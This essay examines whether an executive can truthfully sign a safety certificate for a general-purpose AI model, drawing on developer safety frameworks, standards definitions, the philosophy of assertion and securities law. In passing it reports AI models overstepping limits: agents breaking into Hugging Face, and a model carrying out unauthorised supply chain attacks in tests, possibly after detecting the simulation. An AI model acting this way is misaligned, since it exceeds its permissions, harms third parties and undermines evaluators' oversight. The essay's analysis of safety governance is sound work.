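# Whether an executive can truthfully certify a general-purpose AI model as safe

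## What a safety certification is and who would sign it

In a safety certification, a named person signs a statement that something is safe, so that others can rely on it. Engineers do this for bridges, and the chief executives of listed American companies sign a similar statement about the annual accounts. The practice hardly exists yet for artificial intelligence. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, put the idea before lawmakers, and state laws, federal bills and the White House accord of September 2026 have since taken up parts of it. The most powerful AI models are difficult to certify because they have no fixed use, nobody can list all the harm they might do, and tests do not reveal everything they can do. It is therefore an open question whether an executive could truthfully certify one as safe.

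Suppose that a company has finished an AI model named Heron. Customers are waiting, and a competitor released a similar model last week. A company lawyer asks the chief executive to sign the statement "I certify that Heron is safe to release." She has read a summary of the tests and trusts the people who ran them. Can she honestly sign, knowing that millions of people will soon use Heron for things that nobody at the company has thought of?

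The signed page differs from the other documents the company will publish that day. The press statement calls Heron "our safest model yet", a claim that no one in particular makes and that hardly anything could prove false. The test report is better, but it may run to hundreds of pages of correct figures, and readers have to work out for themselves what the figures amount to. On the signed page, one identifiable person, the signatory, commits herself to one claim that is definite enough to turn out wrong. She knows that a regulator, a hospital or an insurer will act on it without repeating the work behind it. Her grounds are the evidence and reasoning she has for the claim.

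If no individual signs a certification, the company as a whole answers for it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over an incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Outsiders already rely on a company's formal word on a small scale. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research, a firm that tests whether models deceive their developers, agreed to work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI gives a "formal attestation" or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell its readers so. The attestation lets outsiders rely on a fact they cannot check, but in the quoted terms it comes from OpenAI and not from a named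 officer.

### General-purpose models and the tests before release

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can use for many tasks its developer did not choose in advance. A program that reads mammograms does one task, so its makers can count how often it gets that task wrong. Heron drafts letters, writes software, explains laboratory methods and operates a computer for its user, so no single error rate covers everything it does.

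A hazard is a way in which such a model could lead to serious harm. A criminal might misuse it, it might make a mistake that someone acts on, or it might do damage through actions that nobody asked for. Developers test for only a few hazards, chosen because they could end in catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only "severe harm", defined as thousands of people dying or suffering grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI has a second, lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The harms in that document include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and its hazards also include large-scale manipulation and loss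 of human control over a model.

The testing has two halves. In the first, the developer tries to find out what the model can do. OpenAI starts with automated tests, and its staff decide in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability. If the results leave doubt, the company can order what it calls deep dives, such as trials by human experts or studies in a real laboratory. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, and include practical problems such as fixing a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. They also give it their best harness, which is the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test. Getting a model to show the most it can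 do is called elicitation.

The other half concerns safeguards, the measures that limit what users can get from a model or what the model can do, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents or a rule that only customers with verified identities may use the model. Developers test safeguards by paying people to get around them and recording how much effort it takes. The residual risk is the danger that remains after accounting for the safeguards.

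### Safety frameworks and thresholds

What happens after the tests depends on the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. The research organisation METR proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies vary a good deal. METR found that nine of the twelve define levels of dangerous ability, and nine set conditions for halting a release.

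Such a level is a threshold that the developer describes in advance, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. For models at that level, Anthropic promises filters for dangerous exchanges, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Google DeepMind calls its version a "Critical Capability Level" and, in a passage quoted by METR, defines it as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow a foreseeable path to severe harm.

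A threshold does not divide safe models from unsafe ones. OpenAI has two in each tracked category, High and Critical, and in September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to customers that month with added safeguards. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In both cases the company knew that the model was dangerous in the wrong hands and judged that its safeguards were enough. Whoever signed for either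 release would be vouching for that judgment, which test scores alone could not settle.

A company can also change its safety framework while a model is on its way to release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version by August 2026. A signatory who certifies that a model meets "our safety framework" should therefore give the version and the date.

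### Who approves a release today

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the central document is the Risk Report. The company's specialists draft it and colleagues look for weak points. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 that post passed from co-founder Sam McCandlish to co-founder Jared Kaplan, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument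 that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models pose anyway.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all the models it has on the market, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The two officers approve a report that must describe the risk remaining after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are no better. The chief executive could therefore approve a report stating that a model is quite dangerous and still release the model without violating the policy. For most of its thresholds, the company adds that it "cannot make guarantees".

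At OpenAI, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, the residual risk, and any notable limits of the information. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff. The group can recommend release if it is confident in the safeguards, ask for more tests, or call for stronger measures. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk.

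The Preparedness Framework says the advisory group cannot "filibuster", so OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model has to pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to the public. It mentions GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that the company has held back. The post is vague about the advisory group's role, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with it.

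Another OpenAI document, the Frontier Governance Framework, comes closer to a certificate. Under it, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. But the company assigns responsibility for complying with the rules to two legal entities, one American and one Irish, and gives oversight in Europe to the Irish company's board. It names no officer who would sign the justification.

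So neither company's approval procedure requires anyone to sign a claim that a model is safe. Executives decide to release the model, and a decision, however wise or reckless, is not true or false. A chief executive who writes "I approve the release of Heron" takes responsibility but says very little that could turn out to be untrue. At OpenAI, the closest thing to a claim of safety is the advisory group's finding that it is confident in the safeguards, but the group does not make the decision. At Anthropic, the same two people judge the risk assessment and make the decision, so their approval would be easier to turn into a certification, though they would be certifying only that the assessment is adequate.

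### Four things a signature could attest to

If the chief executive in the opening scene asks for a different sentence, the lawyer can offer four kinds.

- An outcome certificate is a statement about how the model will behave or what harm it will cause: "Heron will not help anyone to kill large numbers of people."
- A process certificate is a statement that the developer carried out specified steps, such as tests and reviews: "Before release, our staff ran on Heron every test that version 4 of our safety framework requires, and I have read the results."
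- An inability claim is a claim that the model cannot do a specified dangerous task under stated conditions: "With internet access and 24 hours of running time, Heron cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help."
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and the signatory would attest that the argument holds: "The attached argument that Heron is safe enough for use by vetted hospitals is sound, and I know of no evidence against it that we have left out."

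Developers already produce raw material for each of these. OpenAI's Safeguards Report estimates residual risk, which is a claim about outcomes. On process, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, and limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A finding that a model falls short of a threshold is an inability claim. Anthropic (2026) made one in February, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged in the same note that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Safety cases are the least developed of the four. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges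 that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as they are for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

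## What "safe" can mean for a model with no fixed use

The lawyer's sentence, "I certify that Heron is safe to release", could mean at least four things: that Heron will do no serious harm, whatever people use it for; that its risk is low enough for society to tolerate; that it gives no real help to anyone trying to cause one of a few named catastrophes; or that it does more good than harm. The chief executive might be able to sign one of these honestly but not another, and the people who rely on her signature cannot tell from the word "safe" which one she meant.

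### No serious harm in any use

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write product standards, warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. The guide, which engineers know as Guide 51, calls this a misunderstanding because every product carries some risk.

The claim is almost certainly false of Heron. The model will have millions of users, and if one nurse copies a wrong dose from it and kills a patient, that death would refute the claim, however well Heron behaved in every other conversation. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that to assess a broad trait such as safety, researchers would need to know how a model behaves in a very large number of situations, and that a few bad exceptions can reverse the verdict.

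The claim that a model is safe is factual, so judging it takes no special authority. But its truth depends on future events, so an executive could confirm it only after everyone had stopped using the model and no longer needed the certificate.

### A risk low enough to tolerate

Engineers use a weaker notion of safety. The 2014 ISO/IEC guide defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". ISO/IEC (1990) similarly defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the 2014 guide treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

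The guide also sets out a procedure in which the maker identifies the likely users, the intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then each hazard. It estimates the risks and reduces them until they are tolerable. A chainsaw maker can do all this, and can foresee misuse such as working on a ladder without goggles. Heron's maker can't complete the first steps, because the likely users are almost everybody and the intended use is whatever they type. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an international dictionary entry for systems that store electricity, sets a stricter test, under which such a system is in a safe state if no conditions that might lead to an intolerable risk can occur. Engineers can list those conditions for a battery, but nobody has such a list for Heron.

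Suppose that Heron's engineers nevertheless put the chance that it will contribute to a mass poisoning in its first year at one in 10,000. Whether Heron is safe still depends on how much risk of this kind people should accept, and someone has to decide that. Habli (2024) argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that this is a social decision, not a technical one, and that the people who would bear the risk should take part in it, or representatives they trust, such as regulators. The ISO/IEC guide is more permissive. It allows cost effectiveness and the limits of what is achievable to help set the acceptable level, so a company in a hurry could argue that whatever risk it has failed to remove is tolerable.

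An executive can therefore judge the size of the risk fairly well, as far as anyone can estimate it, but she is a poor judge of whether other people should bear it. If a regulator had set a limit on that risk, she could certify that Heron stays below it. Without one, she would be setting the limit herself and certifying that her own product meets it.

### No real help towards a catastrophe

Developers' safety frameworks come closest to this meaning, since they focus on a short list of severe harms. In its post on Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI says its safeguards have to cover two routes to severe harm in cybersecurity: misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model. A certificate with this meaning would be false if Heron gave a terrorist real help with a nerve agent, but it would remain true if its dosing errors killed a hundred patients, because medical error is not on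 the list.

Judging whether a model gives "real help" also requires a comparison. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recommend assessing marginal risk, the danger a model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technology. They reported that models anyone could download added little risk in automated searches for security flaws but substantial risk in making sexual images of people without their consent. The finding on security flaws may no longer hold. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, in a December test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

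If a competitor releases a model as dangerous as Heron, the help that Heron adds shrinks, and a false certificate could become true without any change to Heron. A signatory who relies on marginal risk should therefore name the products she compared and the date of the comparison.

Biologists and security specialists can judge whether the model would really help attackers, and governments may know things about attackers that the company does not. The developer has most of the evidence about the model itself. An executive with good advisers is a reasonable judge of these risks, provided someone outside the company has written the list of catastrophes.

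### Benefits greater than risks

Regulators approve medicines by weighing benefits against risks, so a cancer drug can pass even though it is not harmless. ISO/IEC noted in 1990 that people who write standards also generally aim for "the most favourable balance between a number of factors". The definition in the American FRONTIER Act also involves weighing benefits against risk.

On this reading, safeguards can count against a model as well as for it, because a filter that hinders attackers may also hinder their victims. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails of American models got in its way. It turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

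To find out whether Heron does more good than harm, someone would have to add up the effects of uses that nobody has thought of yet, and then decide how many hours of saved office work make up for one death. Customers and shareholders would get most of the benefit, while a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster with Heron's help may never have used it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) also leaves trade-offs of this kind to the people affected or their representatives. A chief executive with shares in the company is among the least suitable people to accept them on the pensioner's behalf. The executive may well be right that Heron does more good than harm, but her signature gives others little reason to believe it.

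### Whether safety belongs to the model

The lawyer's sentence treats safety as a property of Heron, like the weight of a car. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this is a mistake. Their argument has four premises.

1. Whether a text does harm often depends on what someone does with it. A phishing email, which lures the reader to a harmful web page, can be word for word an ordinary email. The malicious part is the page.
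2. The model does not see the page, and an attacker can keep it hidden.
3. The model can therefore rule out phishing only by refusing to write emails at all.
4. Refusing all emails would block far too many legitimate uses.

Some researchers conclude that nobody can make a model safe against misuse by changing the model alone, and that the question "is it safe?" has no meaning until someone specifies a context. Defences against phishing therefore belong mostly in email scanners and lists of blocked sites. The same reasoning applies to biology, where most of what a terrorist would ask looks like ordinary laboratory work, and to propaganda, because a propagandist can have the model summarise true news stories and add the misleading context himself.

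Narayanan and Kapoor apply the claim mainly to misuse and say it holds less strongly for accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that exception when a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine who has consented.

The premise that the model cannot see the malicious part looks weaker than it did in 2024. A model that operates a computer might write the email, build the fake bank page and collect the passwords, and would then be able to see the whole fraud. A careful attacker can still divide the work among several accounts. There is also some evidence that a developer can weaken a dangerous ability without making the model refuse a whole field. In October 2026 AISI reported on biological models whose developers had left dangerous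 material out of the training data, and found this safeguard "effective and selective".

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that changing the model itself is sometimes a sensible way to improve safety. Other measures belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and he finds blanket statements that exclude either approach unhelpful.

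The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Better brakes make a car safer on almost any road, but nobody can say whether 100 kilometres an hour is safe without knowing the road. O'Keefe is talking about improvements, and a developer can truthfully say that a new version of Heron refuses more dangerous requests than the old one. The lawyer's sentence judges whether the model is safe overall, and on that question Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument. The main exception is a model too weak to do serious harm in any realistic setting. A developer cannot claim that exception for a hazard on which its model has reached a Critical threshold.

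The setting can also make a powerful model harmless. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover imagines a system that can give only two answers, "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it is.

### Safety before anyone knows the use

McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, use "downstream safety" for the traditional practice of assessing a system where people will use it. They use "upstream safety" for what AI developers mostly work on, which is the safety of the model before anyone has chosen a use. The York group's example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory the people at risk are likely to be the maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science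 of Safe AI* (2025), participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop also concluded that safety depends on the setting. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance.

Carmakers have a procedure for assessing a part before they know which car it will go into. One of the York authors advised on an electric motor assessed this way. A car might have one motor on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the back only, and covering all the variants was more complex than analysing one actual design. Upstream certification can therefore work if someone can go through all the uses, of which a motor has perhaps a dozen. Nobody can do this for Heron, because its uses are unlimited.

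Missing context also makes test results hard to interpret. Traditional safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, or fewer. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to get around an AI model's safeguards have succeeded in tens of per cent of cases. Whether such a high success rate is intolerable depends on what the model is doing at the time.

A hospital that uses Heron on its wards could make a downstream assessment, because it knows its patients and staff. But Habli points out that such organisations often lack access to the model and its training data, so they cannot accurately estimate the likelihood of harm. The developer's chief executive, who knows the model but not the wards, could tell the hospital how Heron tends to fail. The hospital could then certify its own use of Heron.

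### Filters, public weights and new tools

In September 2026, AISI reported simulated tests in which it had switched off GPT-6 Astra's filters. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a supply chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that others use.

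Without filters, Astra took unauthorised actions of the kind that OpenAI says its safeguards must cover, so it would be hard to certify as safe even if "safe" ruled out only catastrophes. With filters, its safety depends on how well they work, which the 29.2% figure does not measure. The figure also does not estimate how often the released product would attack anyone. The tests took place in a simulation, which Astra may have detected. The result does show how much the company depends on its filters. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks guards below safe design because even well-designed guards can fail, and people get around them.

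By contrast, OpenAI reports in its safety overview of Astra that, in its own tests, the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings may be correct, because the tests differed. But an executive who had certified that Astra was "safer than its predecessor" would have had good evidence both for and against the claim. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

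Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work, anyone can run the model on their own computers, leave out the filters and train it further. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, but a company that has published the weights cannot watch the copies or recall them. It can count only on the safeguards inside the model, and AISI warned that the protection it found in the biological models might not survive further training. An executive who called such a model safe in any strong sense would have to vouch for every altered copy that anyone might make.

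She might say instead that attackers already had what her model offers. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models with public weights, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This supports her case only partly. If the closed models had filters and a company watching for misuse, publishing the same abilities without those safeguards gives attackers something new.

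Finally, suppose that nobody touches Heron's weights or filters, but a customer connects it to a machine that orders and mixes chemicals. That connection could make a true certificate false. Less dramatic changes matter too. According to Help Net Security, AISI acknowledged that the models in its December test might have done better with a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) concludes that nobody can assess safety properties apart from the surrounding system. The surroundings can also reduce the danger. The simulated network had no security staff to respond to the attack, and a company with a competent team would have less to fear from the same models.

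### What the sentence has to specify

The forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that calling a system safe means nothing if nothing would count as unsafe. A commenter objected that a metal rod in a car is equally safe whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. That is true, but a certificate is meant to inform people, and without a standard they cannot know what would prove it wrong. For Heron, the chief executive would have to settle five matters before her sentence had a definite meaning.

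The executive has to name the version of the model she is certifying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety argument could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. OpenAI made a similar distinction after the bad result in the December test. It said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The certificate should therefore list the safeguards and state whether any customer can have them removed.

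*Safe for Whom?* (2025) emphasises that safety depends on who is using a system and for what purpose. Advice on fasting that is harmless to a dietitian may be dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder. The period needs an end date because tools and attackers change, and because ISO/IEC expects people to review the tolerable level of risk as technology and knowledge develop.

The certificate must also specify the harms it covers. The guide advises avoiding the word "safe" where possible and naming the objective instead, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". Heron's certificate might then omit "safe" and read: "From 1 March to 31 August, Heron 3.1, when hospitals we have vetted use it through our own service with the filters listed in the annex, will not give anyone more help in making a chemical or biological weapon than a search engine gives today." The chief executive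 may not be able to establish that this is true, but it is clear what would make it false.

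## What makes a signed statement truthful, and the argument that none could be

The certificate for the vetted hospitals has a definite meaning, so the chief executive can ask whether she would be honest in signing it. A signed statement can fail because the signatory does not believe it, because she lacks adequate grounds for it, or because it is false. A plain lie usually has all three faults, but each can occur without the others.

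Suppose three companies each sell a model to vetted hospitals, and each chief executive signs a certificate, worded like Heron's, that until the end of August the model will not give anyone more help with a chemical or biological weapon than a search engine does.

- Adams signs between two meetings without opening the file. She assumes that somebody would have told her about any problem. The model turns out to be exactly as she certified.
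- Baker reads the test reports, has outsiders repeat the test he trusts least, and signs only when the results satisfy him. In June a hospital technician finds a way of questioning the model that no tester had tried, and gets real help with a nerve agent.
- Clark has evidence as good as Baker's. She is 99% sure, signs the page without mentioning the other 1%, and nothing goes wrong.

Adams believes her statement and it is true, but she has no grounds for it. Baker believes his statement and has grounds for it, but it is false. Clark seems to meet all three conditions, but a hospital that learned of her 1% might feel that she had withheld something.

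### What each signatory did wrong

To assert something is to state flatly that it is so, and philosophers disagree about what a speaker needs before she may do this. Vollet (2020) lists the main candidates as truth, belief, knowledge, reasonable or justified belief, and warrant. The best-known proposal is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, under which people must assert only what they know.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for Williamson's rule. "Heron is safe, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Listeners can fairly ask "How do you know?" about almost any flat statement, even if the speaker never mentioned knowledge. If she answers "Well, I think so", they take her to have backed down. Critics reply that people who ask how she knows only want her reasons, and that good reasons satisfy them.

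Most accounts of assertion fault Adams. She fails the knowledge norm because her belief was correct by luck, so she did not know what she certified. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey ask only that a statement be credible or reasonable to believe, and she fails that test too. Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, also rejects the knowledge norm, but he would replace it with justified belief, which she lacks. Her statement satisfies a rule that requires only truth, but even that rule counts against her indirectly, because following it takes evidence of which things are true. Adams would have signed just as readily if the model had been dangerous, so the hospitals learned nothing from her signature, though they came to no harm by relying on it.

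Critics of Williamson often cite speakers like Baker. Nobody can know something false, so Baker broke the knowledge norm, which seems harsh because he did everything one could ask. Turri defends the norm in *Objections and Replies*, but says the objection based on reasonable statements made without knowledge is probably the "most popular and persistent". Williamson answers that Baker has an excuse, because he reasonably took himself to know. Others would change the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, Neri Marsili treats truth as the aim of assertion, so a speaker who says something false has failed but has not necessarily done anything forbidden.

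Marsili's view suits certificates well. Baker was truthful even though his certificate was false. He owes the hospitals a prompt withdrawal, and he stops being truthful if he leaves the certificate in force after hearing about the technician. In this sense, a truthful certification requires the signer to believe the statement and have adequate grounds for it. The grounds matter because they make the statement likely to be true.

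### Ninety-nine per cent sure

Clark's case resembles a well-known puzzle about lotteries. A ticket in a very large lottery will almost certainly lose. Yet many people think it wrong for the holder to say flatly, before the draw, "my ticket will lose", and many also deny that she knows it will. Williamson can explain that people think the statement wrong because they think she doesn't know it. Douven and Lackey, whose rules permit the statement, need another explanation for why it sounds wrong.

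Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows a problem with treating high probability as enough to accept a statement. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts that each ticket will lose must also accept that no ticket will win, which she knows is false. Similarly, if Clark signs 100 certificates, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At least one is probably false, even though she could defend each one individually.

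Whether Clark knows what she certified depends on where her 1% comes from. If one in every 100 models that passed the same tests later failed, she is in much the same position as the ticket holder. If she merely grants that anyone can be mistaken, her doubt is the sort people can have about almost everything they know. She would violate Jason Stanley's certainty norm either way. He points out that "it is safe, but I'm not certain that it is" also sounds wrong.

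She could have avoided the problem by including the 99% in the statement. A hospital might accept a 1% chance of error about a scheduling program but not about nerve agents, and it can make that choice only if it knows the number.

Clark might answer that her certificate concerns the next six months, and that people often make predictions without knowing that they will come true. The philosopher Matthew Weiner uses such predictions to argue against the knowledge norm. But a hospital that reads "I certify" is unlikely to take it for a forecast. Turri ranks statements by the credibility they require, with conjectures below assertions and guarantees above them, and a certificate looks more like a guarantee. Under Sanford Goldberg's rule, the grounds a speaker needs depend on what she and her audience can reasonably take each other to expect. Readers of a certificate cannot repeat the tests,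 and lives may depend on whether it is right, so Clark would also need strong grounds under his rule.

Philosophers have not settled which of these rules is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that speakers, unlike chess players, have no rule book to consult when they disagree. A legislature can write one for certificates, specifying how sure the signatory has to be.

### "We believe the model is safe"

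A cautious lawyer might suggest starting the sentence with "we believe". The leading American case on that phrase is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare was the country's largest provider of pharmacy services to nursing home residents. In 2005, it sold shares with a statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law (Los Angeles Times, 2015). The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers.

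Pension funds that had bought Omnicare shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in the document a company files before it sells shares. Investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The funds accepted that Omnicare was sincere, but argued that a company that writes "we believe we are following the law" tells investors that it is in fact following the law.

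The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. It imagined a chief executive who announces that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor released a sharper one a month earlier. Her statement is false, even though she believes it. If she had begun with "I believe", it would have been true, because she did believe it. An opinion counts as a false statement of fact only if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false supporting fact, such as a claim that the televisions use a patented technology when they do not.

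But a sincere opinion can still mislead. The Court held that a company is liable if it leaves out important facts about how it formed an opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. Someone who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects that the company looked into the question seriously and that its lawyers did not advise the opposite, but not that every lawyer agreed. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company need not disclose those doubts, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone, and told them to look for a specific omitted fact, such as a lawyer's alleged warning that one contract carried a "heightened risk".

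Section 11 applies to the sale of securities, so *Omnicare* does not settle who is liable for a certificate about an AI model. Its reasoning about how readers understand opinions applies more widely, because the Court drew on the general law of misrepresentation. Under that law, an opinion from someone with special knowledge can imply that she knows facts that justify it. A developer knows far more about its model than a hospital does, so its opinion that the model is safe could carry the same implication.

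Adding "We believe" would therefore keep Baker's statement true even after the technician's discovery. It would help Clark a little because it expresses some doubt, though readers couldn't tell whether she meant 1% or 30%. It wouldn't help Adams, because people who read a signed safety certificate expect the signer to have investigated, and she hadn't.

The example of the junior lawyer needs care when applied to AI tests. Lawyers weigh arguments, and six good opinions may outweigh one. But if six testers fail to get Heron to help with a nerve agent and the most junior member of the team succeeds, his result shows that Heron can give that help, despite their failures. An executive who left his result out of her statement would mislead her readers.

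The U.S. Supreme Court also observed that readers assume more work went into a precise opinion than a vague one. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests that someone has counted, while "enough supply on hand to meet demand" suggests less work. "We believe Heron is safe" is easier to sign than "we believe Heron cannot supply the missing steps for making a nerve agent", but by the same reasoning it implies less investigation, and it gives the hospital less information.

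Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact, but thought his colleagues read too much into the words "we believe". He argued that people who rely on an expert also trust the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. If courts decide instead, anyone who loses money through a mistaken opinion can complain afterwards that the expert investigated too little. *Supreme Court's Omnicare Decision Muddies Section 11 Opinion Liability Standards* (2015), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also describes the Court's standard as "amorphous" and its likely results as unpredictable.

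The majority answered that a company can protect itself by disclosing the basis of its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. Scalia wondered whether anyone would then have to write "in my highly tentative estimation". For AI models, the majority's advice is better. Developers and outsiders disagree about how much testing is enough, so a reader cannot know what inquiry a developer considered adequate unless the developer describes it. An honest signatory who writes "We believe Heron is safe" says nothing false, but she still needs grounds for that belief, and it would be prudent to attach them.

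### The argument that nobody could truthfully certify

A sceptic can argue that no executive has such grounds, however careful and sincere she is.

1. A signatory certifies truthfully only if she has adequate grounds for everything she certifies.
2. To certify that a general-purpose model is safe is to make a claim about all the uses it will meet after release.
3. At release, her grounds come from tests of hazards that the developer has listed and of abilities that the testers have elicited.
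4. Such tests are not adequate grounds for a claim about all those uses.
5. Therefore nobody can truthfully certify, at release, that a general-purpose model is safe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to reject at least one of them.

An opponent of premise 1 could compare the certificate to a warranty. A company that guarantees a kettle for five years does not need to know that it will last, because it only promises to pay if the kettle breaks. An executive might say that her signature is also a promise to pay, so she needs a good insurer more than good evidence. But a hospital needs to know whether Heron is safe before using the model on its wards. Compensation is a poor substitute for safety after a mass poisoning, and the company might not have the money. The executive can add a promise to pay, but the hospital still needs her to have grounds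 for saying that the model is safe.

Premise 2 is easier to avoid, because the signatory can certify less. The hospital certificate names a version, a group of users, a period and two kinds of weapon, so the premise is false of it and the argument does not apply. However, if a company opens Heron to everyone, narrowing the certificate does not reduce the number of uses and leaves most of them uncertified. If the company's advertisements then call Heron "certified safe", the public will think the certificate covers far more than it does.

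### Grounds other than tests

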